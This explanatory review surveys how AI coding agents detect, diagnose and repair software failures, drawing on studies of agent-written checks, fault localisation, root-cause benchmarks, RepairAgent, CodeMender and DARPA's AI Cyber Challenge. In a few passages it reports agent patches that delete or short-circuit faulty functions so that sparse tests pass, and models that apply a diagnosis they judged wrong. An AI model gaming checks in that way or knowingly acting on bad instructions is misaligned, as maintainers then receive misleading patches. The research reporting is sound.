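The miss rates are uncertain because the study used few programs with checks outside Seaquest and few kinds of change. When Cao and colleagues pooled all comparable programs, the lower bounds of the 95% intervals for the share of failures missed were 40% in Seaquest, 44% in service autoscaling and 8% in Kangaroo. They could be confident that the checks missed more than half only in AppWorld, where the lower bound was 73%. They chose the AppWorld definition of failure, under which a day counts as a failure unless the whole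 report is correct, after two earlier definitions produced too few failures. But they then repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of failures.

The agents were much better at repair. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks. Repaired Seaquest programs reached 81% of their original score, up from 5% before the repair. But three changes caused nearly all the failures in the Seaquest repair test, so its result covers only a few kinds of problem. Two weaker open models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, usually failed to repair their service autoscaling programs.

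### Why the checks missed so many failures

One Seaquest program checked that the number of divers on board went up by one whenever the submarine touched a diver. The researchers then made divers swim away from the submarine, so it never touched one again and the check never produced a result. The program's other checks still passed because steering, firing and oxygen worked as before. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero, but no alarm went off in any of the ten runs.

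The check was correct, but it tested only what happened on contact, not whether contact still happened. A more sensitive alarm would not have helped, because there were no contradictions. Across the Seaquest programs, an alarm that went off at the first contradiction, regardless of the number of confirmations, would have missed only 11% of failures, but it would also have gone off in 79% of runs where nothing had changed.

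Counting how often each check applied was more useful. The researchers used ordinary runs to learn the normal range of confirmations and contradictions for each check, and raised an alarm when the counts fell outside those ranges. This cut missed failures in Seaquest from 52% to 15%, with false alarms in 4% of unchanged runs. They had tuned the rule on the same data, but it also did fairly well on Codex programs they had not used for tuning, missing 11% to 20% of failures. It missed 48% of failures in service autoscaling programs written by six other models.

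In another test, the researchers left the programs alone and added 32 randomly chosen statistics from the general monitor to their checks. Missed failures fell to 4% in Seaquest and service autoscaling, and to 15% in Kangaroo. This shows that the records contained signs of the failures, but not that an agent would find them unaided. When the researchers asked Codex to monitor everything, its monitors caught every Seaquest failure but also went off in 99.8% of unchanged runs.

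Explaining the purpose of the checks more clearly had a much larger effect. The researchers added a paragraph telling Codex that only a broken check could call it back. Missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in new Seaquest programs and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. False alarms in unchanged Seaquest runs rose only from 6% to 10%. The researchers reported that they had wrongly predicted Codex would still miss many failures.

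All 16 of the new Seaquest programs included a deadline for progress, such as completing the next rescue within a certain time. Without those deadlines, their checks would have missed 70% of failures, about as many as before. In AppWorld, Codex compared answers that should agree, such as a filtered list and the result of applying the same filter to the full list.

The same paragraph did little to help the three open models tested in AppWorld. Qwen3.8-27B's miss rate fell slightly, from 94% to 84%, while gemma-4-31B's rose from 86% to 100%. Mistral-Medium-3.5's rose from 51% to 87%, but its earlier figure was misleadingly low because half of its programs had raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything was wrong. A developer relying on this kind of instruction would therefore need to test it with the model they use.

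### What a missed alarm costs

Cao and colleagues estimated the lost success by replaying ten-day deployments from recorded runs. The environment changed just before day 4, and an alarm could trigger the agent only once. They divided each program's total success over the ten days by what the original program would have achieved without the change. The results below are for Codex programs that had their own checks and failed after the change.

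| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A monitor Codex wrote later, on request | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

If the program's own checks still triggered repairs, a repairer that always restored the original performance would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in service autoscaling. For Codex, then, better detection helped far more than better repair would have. For Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, even the general monitor helped little, because their repairs rarely worked.

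Part of the Seaquest gap arises because the agent could be called only once per deployment. In 22 of the 61 Seaquest deployments, the program's own checks never called the agent, and in another 24 they used the one call before anything had changed. If those early calls had not counted toward the limit, the program's checks would have reached 0.60, still well below the general monitor's 0.81.

Needless calls also take time and money. In service autoscaling, the researchers repeated the comparison with harmless changes included. The general monitor called the agent in 83% of deployments and the programs' own checks in 42%. Even with a full day of the program's work deducted for each call, the general monitor had the higher value, 0.81 against 0.70. It kept that lead until the deduction reached 3.7 days per call. But where the program was still working, the general monitor's calls were a net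 loss at the one-day deduction, so such a sensitive monitor makes sense mainly where repair sessions take little time and money or harmful changes are common.

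## Diagnosing the root cause

An alarm reports a failure, but a repair has to remove the fault that caused it, which can be far away in the code. Suppose the owners of the archive service have now added a check that rejects any file name containing "../". Some archiving programs write special characters as codes, such as "%20" for a space and "%2f" for a slash, so the service also decodes each name after the check and before it writes the file. A file named "..%2f..%2fconfig/settings" passes the check because its name does not contain "../". Decoding then turns the name into "../../config/settings", and the service overwrites its own configuration.

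A service might check an uploaded file's name before decoding it, which lets an attacker write files outside the target folder and damage the service's settings. If the service later crashes when it reads those settings, an agent that looked only at the crash could make the code ignore damaged settings. The crash would stop, but an attacker could still write files outside the target folder. The check and the decoder each work as intended, but the service runs them in the wrong order. The right repair is to decode the name before checking it.

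### Narrowing down the cause

Diagnosis usually starts with reproducing the failure, because testing an explanation requires a way to trigger the failure again. The input that first caused it is often large. If a customer's archive of 1,000 files triggers the failure, an agent can split it in half, test each half and keep one that still fails. About ten rounds of halving leave a single file. The delta debugging algorithm automates this. If neither half fails alone, for example because the failure requires two files together, the algorithm tries removing smaller pieces. Each test must confirm that the failure is still the original one, or the search may end up isolating a different bug.

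The agent can then shorten the file name in the same way until only "..%2fx" is left. If it replaces "%2f" with a slash, the service rejects the file. Two names that mean the same thing give opposite results, which suggests the fault involves decoding.

The agent can also search the project's change history. If an old version passes the test and the current one fails, the agent tests the version halfway between them and keeps halving the remaining range until it reaches a single change. About ten tests are enough for 1,000 changes, and the version-control program Git has a command for this, `git bisect`. In the archive service, the search would probably find the change that introduced decoding. However, the search can also end at a change that merely exposed an older fault, and an intermittent failure can lead it to the wrong change. It would not have found the service's original fault, the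 missing check, because every earlier version also lacked the check.

### Scoring suspicious lines

Spectrum-based fault localisation compares which lines of code run during failing and passing tests. A line that runs mostly during failing tests is more suspicious. The Ochiai score, one widely used measure, is defined for a line *s* as:

score(*s*) = failed(*s*) / √(total failed × (failed(*s*) + passed(*s*)))

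Here failed(*s*) and passed(*s*) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. A line scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does.

Suppose the archive service has two failing tests, both with encoded attacks, and eight passing tests. Two of the passing tests use a plain "../", which the service correctly rejects. One uses the harmless name "my%20photo.jpg", and five use ordinary names. The service calls the decoder only when a name contains a percent sign.

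| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the name | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Write the file | 2 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Check for "../" | 2 | 8 | 0.45 |
| Reject the file | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The decoding line scores 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82, and the check, which all ten tests run, scores 2 / √(2 × 10) = 0.45. The ranking leads to the right part of the program, but the decoding line itself is not wrong. An agent that deleted it would stop the attack but break every name that contains an encoded space.

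The scores also depend on the tests. Without the photo test, the decoding line would get the maximum score of 1, and nothing would stop an agent from deleting it. Lines that always run together get the same score, so the method cannot separate them.

### Tracing causes and testing hypotheses

An agent can also work backwards from the failure, tracing each wrong value to its source. The damaged settings came from a write to the wrong path. The service built that path from a decoded name, which it had checked only in its encoded form. To confirm that a link in this chain is a cause, the agent has to change it and run the program again. If the attack fails when the service decodes the name before checking it, and works again when the agent restores the old order, then the order is a cause of the failure.

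There may be several plausible explanations. This upload route may skip the check entirely, or the check may run too early. Uploading a file with a plain "../" in its name distinguishes the two, because the service will accept the file if the route has no check and reject it if the check merely runs too early. RepairAgent, which is built around this method, states hypotheses about a bug and revises them as results come in. It moves between understanding the bug, collecting information and trying fixes, and each stage allows only certain tools. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents keep a record of competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, so that an early guess does not determine every later query.

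### Giving repair agents a cause chain

A tool called FORECAST does part of this work before the repair agent starts. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, describe how it compares failing and passing tests in more detail than which lines ran:

1. It runs the failing tests and the passing tests that share code with them, recording which conditions held, how values compared, where the program set and used each variable, and which functions it called.
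2. It merges the runs into one tree of function calls. At each function that both kinds of run reach, it picks the observation that best separates them. It also notes any call that only a failing run made.
3. It discards weak observations, keeps at most ten, puts them in the order in which they occurred, and adds them to the bug report.

FORECAST measures separation with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

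MCC = (*tp* × *tn* − *fp* × *fn*) / √((*tp* + *fp*)(*tp* + *fn*)(*tn* + *fp*)(*tn* + *fn*))

For failing runs, *tp* counts the observations with the feature and *fn* counts those without it. For passing runs, the corresponding counts are *fp* and *tn*. A score of 1 means the feature perfectly separates failing runs from passing ones, and 0 means it has no relation to failure. If each test counts as one observation, "the decoding line ran" scores 0.76 in the archive example. FORECAST normally drops features that score below 0.6.

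FORECAST produces an ordered list of differences but does not check that one causes the next. In the paper's own example, a calculator adds when it should subtract. The most useful entry, a call to the subtraction code that no passing run had made, scored 0.66. An entry unrelated to the fault, about the left-hand number in a multiplication, scored a perfect 1.00 because it happened to differ between the few runs available.

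The researchers tested five repair agents on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests from Python projects. Each agent ran on two models, with and without the cause chain. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved, meaning the patch passed the project's own tests.

| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With cause chain | Qwen3.5 27B alone | With cause chain |
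|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0 | 67.0 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| SWE-agent | 53.3 | 71.3 | 23.0 | 54.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7 | 70.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| RepairAgent | 44.3 | 89.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Agentless | 29.0 | 56.7 | 31.7 | 40.0 |
| All five | 48.5 | 70.9 | 31.2 | 56.1 |

All ten gains were statistically significant and held up when the researchers repeated the runs. RepairAgent's 89.3% is not comparable with the other agents' results, because RepairAgent could run the tests that decided whether an issue counted as resolved. AutoCodeRover could also run those tests. Both agents had this access with and without the cause chain, so it does not explain their gains.

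The other three agents never saw those tests, so the chain might have helped them only by leaking information from the tests. The researchers checked this with mini-SWE-agent and Qwen3.5. On average, the agent resolved 118 issues alone and 198 with the chain. When given the failing tests and their output instead of the chain, it resolved 150, a gain 40% as large as the chain's. With the ten methods that Ochiai ranked most suspicious, it resolved 126, a gain 10% as large as the chain's. It resolved the most issues, 234, with both the chain and the test output.

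The content of the chain mattered too. Mini-SWE-agent kept 40% of the gain when Smytzek and colleagues shuffled the entries, and 9% when they left only the locations. Yet about half of the chains they inspected by hand contained no entry near the fault. They think the chain helps by showing what the failing test exercises and how its run differs from the others.

FORECAST needs a test that reproduces the failure, and many bug reports come without one. The study used tests that developers had written alongside the real fix, so it does not show how well the method works when an agent has to write the tests. Both models ran without extended reasoning, and a stronger model that can diagnose more on its own may gain less. The median diagnosis took 40 minutes of computing time, and the longest took 10.9 hours. However, with Claude Haiku 4.5, FORECAST cut the model cost of repair from $0.85 to $0.49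 per resolved issue.

### Diagnosing cloud incidents

In a large online service, the failure and the fault may be in different programs run by different teams. Investigators rely mainly on three kinds of record. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use. Logs are messages that programs write about events. Traces follow one request through the services that handle it and show how long each took.

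In the payment service whose cache grows without limit, metrics would show memory use rising. A trace would show the checkout page waiting for the payment service, and logs might show that the service kept pausing to free memory. None of these identifies the release that introduced the cache, so an investigator also needs the deployment records. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, concludes that the models help most by combining such evidence into one structured hypothesis, rather than by reasoning alone.

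A system's records can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues point out that retries and queues can make a service affected by a fault elsewhere look worse than the faulty service itself. Traces often cover only a sample of requests, averages hide short spikes, and clocks on different machines disagree. If the evidence needed to choose between explanations is missing, an agent has to take another measurement or report that it cannot determine the cause.

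*OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examined a trading system that performed poorly for part of 2026, while its operator and AI agents were changing its code and settings. Nobody had recorded which version produced each recommendation, so the researchers could not identify the cause. They propose storing the exact code, settings and inputs behind every recommendation, but have not tested whether this improves diagnosis.

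#### Results on OpenRCA

OpenRCA is a benchmark of 335 real failures with 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. In each task, the model must identify one or more of the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began, to within a minute, in a half-hour window. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model in the original study solved about 11% of cases, even with a specialised agent.

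*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports more recent scores, obtained with GPT-5.2. It compares the benchmark's own agent, which writes code to explore the raw data, with a system that uses fixed thresholds to extract unusual readings before the model starts to reason. It also tests the effect of adding rules about which readings indicate which fault. The table gives the percentage of cases in which every requested answer was correct. Market 1 and Market 2 are two deployments of the same system.

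| Method | Market 1 | Market 2 | Bank | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA's agent | 11.4 | 16.7 | 27.9 | 29.4 |
| Extracted readings, no added rules | 17.1 | 14.1 | 27.9 | 35.3 |
| With hand-written rules | 25.7 | 24.4 | 36.8 | 56.9 |
| With rules learned from Market 1 | – | 35.9 | – | – |
| Learned rules, no fixed reasoning steps | – | 42.3 | – | – |

Knowledge of the particular system seems to matter a great deal. The learned rules raised the Market 2 score from 14.1% to 35.9%, a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A model derived these rules from Market 1 cases and their correct answers, so an operator would need a set of incidents that had already been diagnosed. The hand-written rules look best on Telecom, but the researchers wrote them using cases from Market 1, Bank and Telecom, which inflates those three scores.

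The fixed reasoning steps included an instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly, since a cause comes before its effects. When Gopal and Krishnan removed only that instruction, the system solved 19 of the 78 Market 2 cases instead of 11, and the median error in the predicted start time fell from 700 seconds to 34. They suspect the instruction did harm because the first readings in a window were often left over from the previous fault. They ran this comparison only once and did not test its significance.

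In 69 of 70 Market 1 cases, the extracted readings included something unusual about the faulty component, so missing data does not explain most of the errors. The evidence was sufficient in at most those 69 cases, because an unusual reading may not single out the right component. OpenRCA's own agent often failed to examine all the files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. *EviRCA* (2026) also found free exploration of raw data costly and unstable, and likewise leaves the extraction to fixed rules.

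Even these low scores may overstate how well the systems would do in practice, because the benchmark gives them the right half-hour window. Older benchmarks could be even easier. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that in most of the older benchmarks' cases, the faulty service has the most prominent symptom, so simple correlation can find it. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (2026) cites OpenRCA 2.0, a later version that also examines the reasoning, as finding that the evidence did not support a large share of correct answers.

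### When a correct diagnosis adds little

Even a perfect diagnosis helps only if the failure can still be repaired. Wang and colleagues tested this by having agents do 32 simulated tasks, such as processing refunds, three times each. In 72 of the 96 runs, they planted a bad decision, such as choosing the wrong customer's order or skipping a policy check. They added one form of help at a time. A run passed only if the final result was correct and the agent had done nothing unsafe.

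| Help given | Correct result | Nothing unsafe | Passed both | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 8.0 |
| Repair after a failed final check | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.1 |
| Detection during the run as well | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 12.5 |
| Localisation of the bad step as well | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 11.2 |

The localiser found the step that caused the problem in all 72 faulty runs, yet this raised the number of passing runs only from 82 to 84, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). There was little room for improvement, because 12 of the 14 runs that failed without localisation had already done something irreversible, such as changing the wrong order and leaving a permanent record. Localisation rescued the other two. It also shortened the work by more than a step on average.

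Detection had a much larger effect because it interrupted the agent before the mistake spread. It also caught every faulty run and stopped none of the 24 sound ones. The mistakes were planted, and real ones would probably be harder to detect and locate. A good diagnosis might matter more in a system that detected mistakes later or less reliably.

### What a wrong diagnosis does to the fix

A wrong diagnosis can make a repair less likely than no diagnosis. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy et al., 2026) tested five models on 538 faulty Python programs, each with a description of what the program should do. It compared three conditions: a correct diagnosis, a confident but wrong one that blamed a real part of the code and specified what to change there, and no diagnosis. The table shows the share of programs that passed all their tests after one attempt.

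| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The three open models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder, did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. In one program, a character walking on a grid could not turn back because the code called `to_back`, but a typo had named the function `to_backt`. The wrong diagnosis blamed the code for turning right. Qwen3-Coder rewrote that code and left the typo, and 94 of the 99 tests failed.

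When Jaiswal and colleagues asked the models separately whether the wrong diagnoses had found the real cause, the models mostly said no. The researchers conclude that models recognise a bad instruction and follow it anyway. That is plausible, but they asked only about wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected nearly every diagnosis would have done just as well. The wrong diagnoses also told the models to make a particular change. A model might be more sceptical of a diagnosis presented as a possibility.

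The models used little or no reasoning in the main test. In a smaller test without a supplied diagnosis, more reasoning did not help, but the study limited each answer to 5,000 tokens (pieces of text), and most models used these up before writing any code. The study therefore provides little evidence about how models perform with a larger token limit. Its programs were also short exercises, which give an agent less to investigate than a real project does.

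Smytzek and colleagues got a very different result when they gave agents a cause chain from another bug in the same project. With Qwen3.5, mini-SWE-agent resolved 119 issues, almost the same number as with no chain. Those chains listed observations about an unrelated failure and contained no instructions, so they may have been easy to ignore. The researchers did not test a misleading chain about the right failure, which is the more dangerous case for an automated loop.

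One safeguard is to test a diagnosis before anyone writes a fix. The software-testing company mabl describes a system in which one agent reads records of another agent's work and reports what failed and why. The company says the reviewing agent is almost always right about what failed but wrong about the reason in 20–25% of cases. These figures come from thousands of sessions, but mabl does not say who judged the explanations. The reviewing agent cannot see the source code, so its error rate may not apply to agents that can.

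A second agent, which can read the code, therefore has to confirm or reject each explanation before a third agent writes the patch. In one case, the first agent reported that a server was failing to delete a step from a test. The second found that the deletion had worked, but another part of the program had restored the step moments later. A patch that retried the deletion would not have fixed the bug.

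## How agents write fixes, and how they did in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Once an agent has a diagnosis, it has to turn it into a change to the code. Most systems do this with much the same loop. All seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used a version of it, as Zhang and colleagues found when they compared the designs. In the archive service, where the check for "../" runs before the decoder, the loop might go like this:

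1. The agent takes the proof of vulnerability, here an archive containing a file named "..%2f..%2fconfig/settings", and looks for the cause.
2. It writes a patch. A first attempt might delete the decoding step.
3. It applies the patch to a clean copy of the program, builds it, uploads the archive again and runs the project's tests. The attack now fails, but so does the test that uploads "my%20photo.jpg".
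4. It adds the output of the failed test to the model's next prompt. This time the model moves the decoding ahead of the check.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a patch passes everything, or until the time or money runs out.
6. It compares the patch with earlier ones and submits it unless it is a duplicate.

Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the automatic checks. A plausible patch can still be wrong, so the number of plausible patches is an upper limit on the number of correct ones.

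### Removing duplicates

The last step is necessary because a fuzzer can produce hundreds of inputs that crash a program through the same fault. In the Challenge's final, the Lacrosse system produced over 1,200 proofs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed. Many systems group crashes by the function in which the program stopped, but this can merge different faults. In the network program shadowsocks-libev, five planted vulnerabilities were in one function and differed only by line number, so grouping by function treated them as one.

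*PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning team used patches to identify duplicates. When a new crash arrives, the system tries the same input on the versions it has already patched, and treats the crash as a duplicate if one of them no longer crashes. When a new patch arrives, the system checks whether it also stops the crashes behind an older patch, and merges the two if it does. In the final, this reduced 99 proofs of planted vulnerabilities to 27 patches.

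The method relies on the patches being correct. A patch that switched off archive uploads would stop every crash in the upload code, making unrelated faults look like duplicates. Kim and colleagues also warn that merging can lead to one complicated patch that addresses several faults.

### Fixed workflows and free agents

In a fixed workflow, developers decide the order of the steps and the model fills in each one, whereas a free agent decides for itself what to do next. RepairAgent, one of the five agents in the FORECAST trial, is a compromise between the two designs. Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel (2024), in *RepairAgent*, gave a model 14 tools and a state machine, which limits the tools available in each of three working states:

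- **Understand the bug.** The agent collects information about the failing tests and the likely location of the fault. Once it states a hypothesis about the cause, it moves to the next state.
- **Collect information.** It searches the project for code that could help with a fix, such as other calls to the same function.
- **Try to fix the bug.** It proposes a patch, and the system runs the tests and undoes the patch if they fail. The system also asks the model for up to 30 variants, because some failed patches are almost right.

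The agent can go back at any time. It stops when it declares success or after 40 rounds.

In one repair, RepairAgent searched for calls similar to the one it suspected was faulty. It found a call in another file that passed a different value, for handling exceptions, and used that value in its fix. GenProg had also borrowed code from elsewhere in the program, but it chose statements at random.

RepairAgent produced plausible patches for 186 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. Bouzenia and colleagues compared these patches with the developers' own fixes and judged 164 to be correct. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5 and cost about 14 cents per bug. ChatRepair, which used the same model in a fixed feedback loop, had fixed 162. RepairAgent fixed more bugs that needed changes to several lines (49 against 29) but fewer that needed a change to only one (115 against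 133). The researchers noticed that it sometimes proposed a complicated fix for a simple bug.

They also removed parts of the system and tested each version on the same 100 bugs:

| Version of RepairAgent | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 23 | 21 | $16 |
| Has to locate the fault itself | 16 | 16 | $29 |
| No state machine | 18 | 14 | $31 |
| No search tools | 14 | 11 | $28 |
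| Remembers only the last round | 9 | 6 | $8 |

Without the state machine, the agent often proposed a fix before it had collected any information. The second row also matters because the full system was given the exact lines that needed changing. Repair researchers commonly assume this information is available, but an agent in a live repair loop doesn't have it. RepairAgent also did worse on newer and more complex bugs, correctly fixing 13 out of 100.

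GPT-3.5 is now very old, and stronger models seem to need less guidance. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with MultiRetrieval, a simple agent built for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and received a proof of each of the Challenge's 63 planted vulnerabilities. Claude Code correctly patched 33 and MultiRetrieval 31, so specialisation made little difference in this test.

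### Running several agents

The top three teams in the Challenge designed their patching systems differently. Trail of Bits, a security company, built Buttercup around a fixed workflow. Its engineers divided the work into small, well-defined tasks and gave these to mid-priced models, which they thought would be good enough. Theori, another security company, gave the agents in RoboDuck much more freedom. Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung, put eight patching agents with different designs into its system, Atlantis. The system stopped work on a vulnerability as soon as one of the agents produced a valid patch.

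PatchIsland is the patching part of Atlantis. Kim and colleagues tested it on 92 planted vulnerabilities from the Challenge's published material, and it produced plausible patches for 84. Buttercup's patcher did so for 57 and RoboDuck's for 16. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Buttercup and RoboDuck, because the researchers had to separate their patchers from the larger systems they were built for.

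The researchers also ran five of their agents separately, five times each. The best two each patched 84 vulnerabilities in at least one run, and the weakest patched 72. All five agents together patched 87, so adding the other four agents to one of the best two gained only three more. By the fifth run, most agents were patching few or no new vulnerabilities, so the extra three probably came from differences in design rather than more attempts.

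Reliability may be a more important benefit. One of the agents depended on a code-navigation tool that sometimes failed, but the others could continue without it. PatchIsland had no system errors in the test, while the two rival patchers had errors in about 9% and 22% of cases.

Running agents in parallel and accepting the first plausible patch can also favour bad patches. Some of Team Atlanta's agents were fast because they removed the faulty function or made it return early, and such patches often pass when a project has few tests. PatchIsland therefore tries agents in order of how often they had produced correct patches during development, and runs only a few at once. The first agent in the order was enough for 91% of the successful repairs.

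### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender has a larger set of tools than most of these systems. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists a debugger, a code browser, static analysis, fuzzing, and solvers that look for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. CodeMender also uses differential testing, which runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. A separate language model acts as a critic and checks the code changes for signs of a regression. If it finds any, the agent revises the patch.

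In one case, the crash report showed that a program had gone past the end of a block of memory. CodeMender used the debugger and a code search to trace the cause to code elsewhere that tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. The final patch changed only a few lines.

CodeMender can also rewrite code before anyone has found a fault in it. Its developers used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image compression library. The annotations make the compiler add bounds checks, which stop the program from reading or writing outside a block of memory. When an annotation caused a compiler error or a failed test, the agent corrected its own work.

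In 2023, attackers used a memory flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner doing anything. Popa and Flynn say that the annotations would have made this flaw impossible to exploit, along with most other flaws of its kind in the annotated code. The underlying mistakes would remain, and a malicious image could probably still crash the program, but a crash is much less serious than an attacker taking control of a phone.

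By October 2025, after six months of development, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submission. Google did not say how many patches the reviewers or the projects' maintainers rejected, so CodeMender's success rate can't be calculated from the 72 fixes.

Google released a preview of CodeMender to its cloud customers on 21 July 2026. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes CodeMender as an agent that scans code, builds an exploit in an isolated environment to confirm each flaw, and then writes and tests a patch for a developer to approve. On the same day, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a model designed to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. Google offers this model with CodeMender only to a small number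 of governments and trusted partners.

Eight days later, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz now passes crash details to CodeMender, which looks for the root cause and attaches a patch to the report (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Because the fuzzer has already crashed the program, the agent rarely wastes time on a false positive. The service covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++.

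The OSS-Fuzz team also responded to complaints about AI-written patches that aren't worth the time it takes to review them. It sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and maintainers can turn the patches off. In November, Google expanded CodeMender's links with the security platform Wiz and added new controls on its agents, according to *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats and fix* (Pogorelec, 2026).

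### The AI Cyber Challenge final

The AI Cyber Challenge final, in August 2025, is the largest public test of complete repair systems so far. Seven of 42 teams qualified. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, and each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

The organisers used real open-source projects, including curl, the network analyser Wireshark and Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for handling archives. They planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Most resembled past vulnerabilities but were new, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in some tasks, and six hours to examine a recent change in others. The organisers planted nothing in a few projects, to see whether the systems would find real flaws.

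The scoring gave most credit for repairs:

- A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points.
- A patch earned up to 6 points. It had to stop every proof that any team or the organisers had for that vulnerability.
- A correct verdict on a warning from a static analyser earned up to 1 point.
- Correctly linking the proof, patch and warning for one vulnerability earned up to 7 points, but a wrong link cost points.

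The value of the first three fell steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied a team's score on each task by a factor that depended on *r*, the share of its submissions that were accurate:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

A team with 90% accuracy lost almost none of its score, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%. The organisers kept the penalty mild to encourage experiments. A patch that stopped the attack but failed the project's tests did not reduce accuracy, because in practice the project's own testing would catch it. Maintainers who had to read the failed patches might want a harsher penalty.

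#### What the systems found and fixed

Between them, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The teams submitted patches after 45 minutes on average.

Early reports gave DARPA's original figure of 70 planted vulnerabilities. The competition's administrator later reduced the count to 63 after a review, and DARPA corrected its announcement. The number found did not change, so the share found rose from 77% to 86%. The 68% patched is a share of all 63, although the corrected announcement still describes it in one place as a share of the vulnerabilities that teams had identified. Teams patched 80% of those they found.

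The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database, list 25, ten in C and 15 in Java, with 12 patched. They do not explain the difference. DARPA had less time to examine the results because it published its count as soon as the final ended. The two counts may also be based on different definitions of a vulnerability. In 14 of the 15 Java cases on the longer list, the program ran out of memory or overflowed its call stack, which some people would call an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability.

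DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task, not per repair. It does not define a task, but Kim and colleagues report that the seven teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,400 tasks. The teams patched 43 planted vulnerabilities, at about $8,300 each, although the total also paid for searching and for much duplicated work. Atlantis alone cost about $103,000 and produced 31 accepted patches, or about $3,300 per patch.

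Language models seem to have helped find vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzers missed. Zhang and colleagues ran such fuzzers on the planted vulnerabilities for up to six hours at a time and found 34. The competing systems found 22 others, which the fuzzers had often missed because the input had to satisfy a complicated format. One was a path traversal flaw in Commons Compress that involved encoded file names, much like the fault in the archive service. Simple agents could repair it by putting the decoding and the check in the right order.

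The systems were less reliable at rejecting false alarms. The organisers sent out 13 static analysis warnings, five of them false. Some systems accepted a warning if they had a matching proof of vulnerability and otherwise gave no verdict, so they could never reject one. BugBuster, which mainly used a language model to assess the warnings, classified 10 of the 13 correctly.

#### Why Atlantis won

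Atlantis finished with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. In the table below, "patches counted" excludes submissions that were neutral under the rules, and spending covers computing and models.

| System | Final score | Points for patches | Patches counted | Patch accuracy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 171.0 | 37 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 100.9 | 24 | 79% | $39,600 |
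| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 101.6 | 63 | 32% | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 68.8 | 60 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 54.3 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 14.2 | 4 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3 | 33% | $7,800 |

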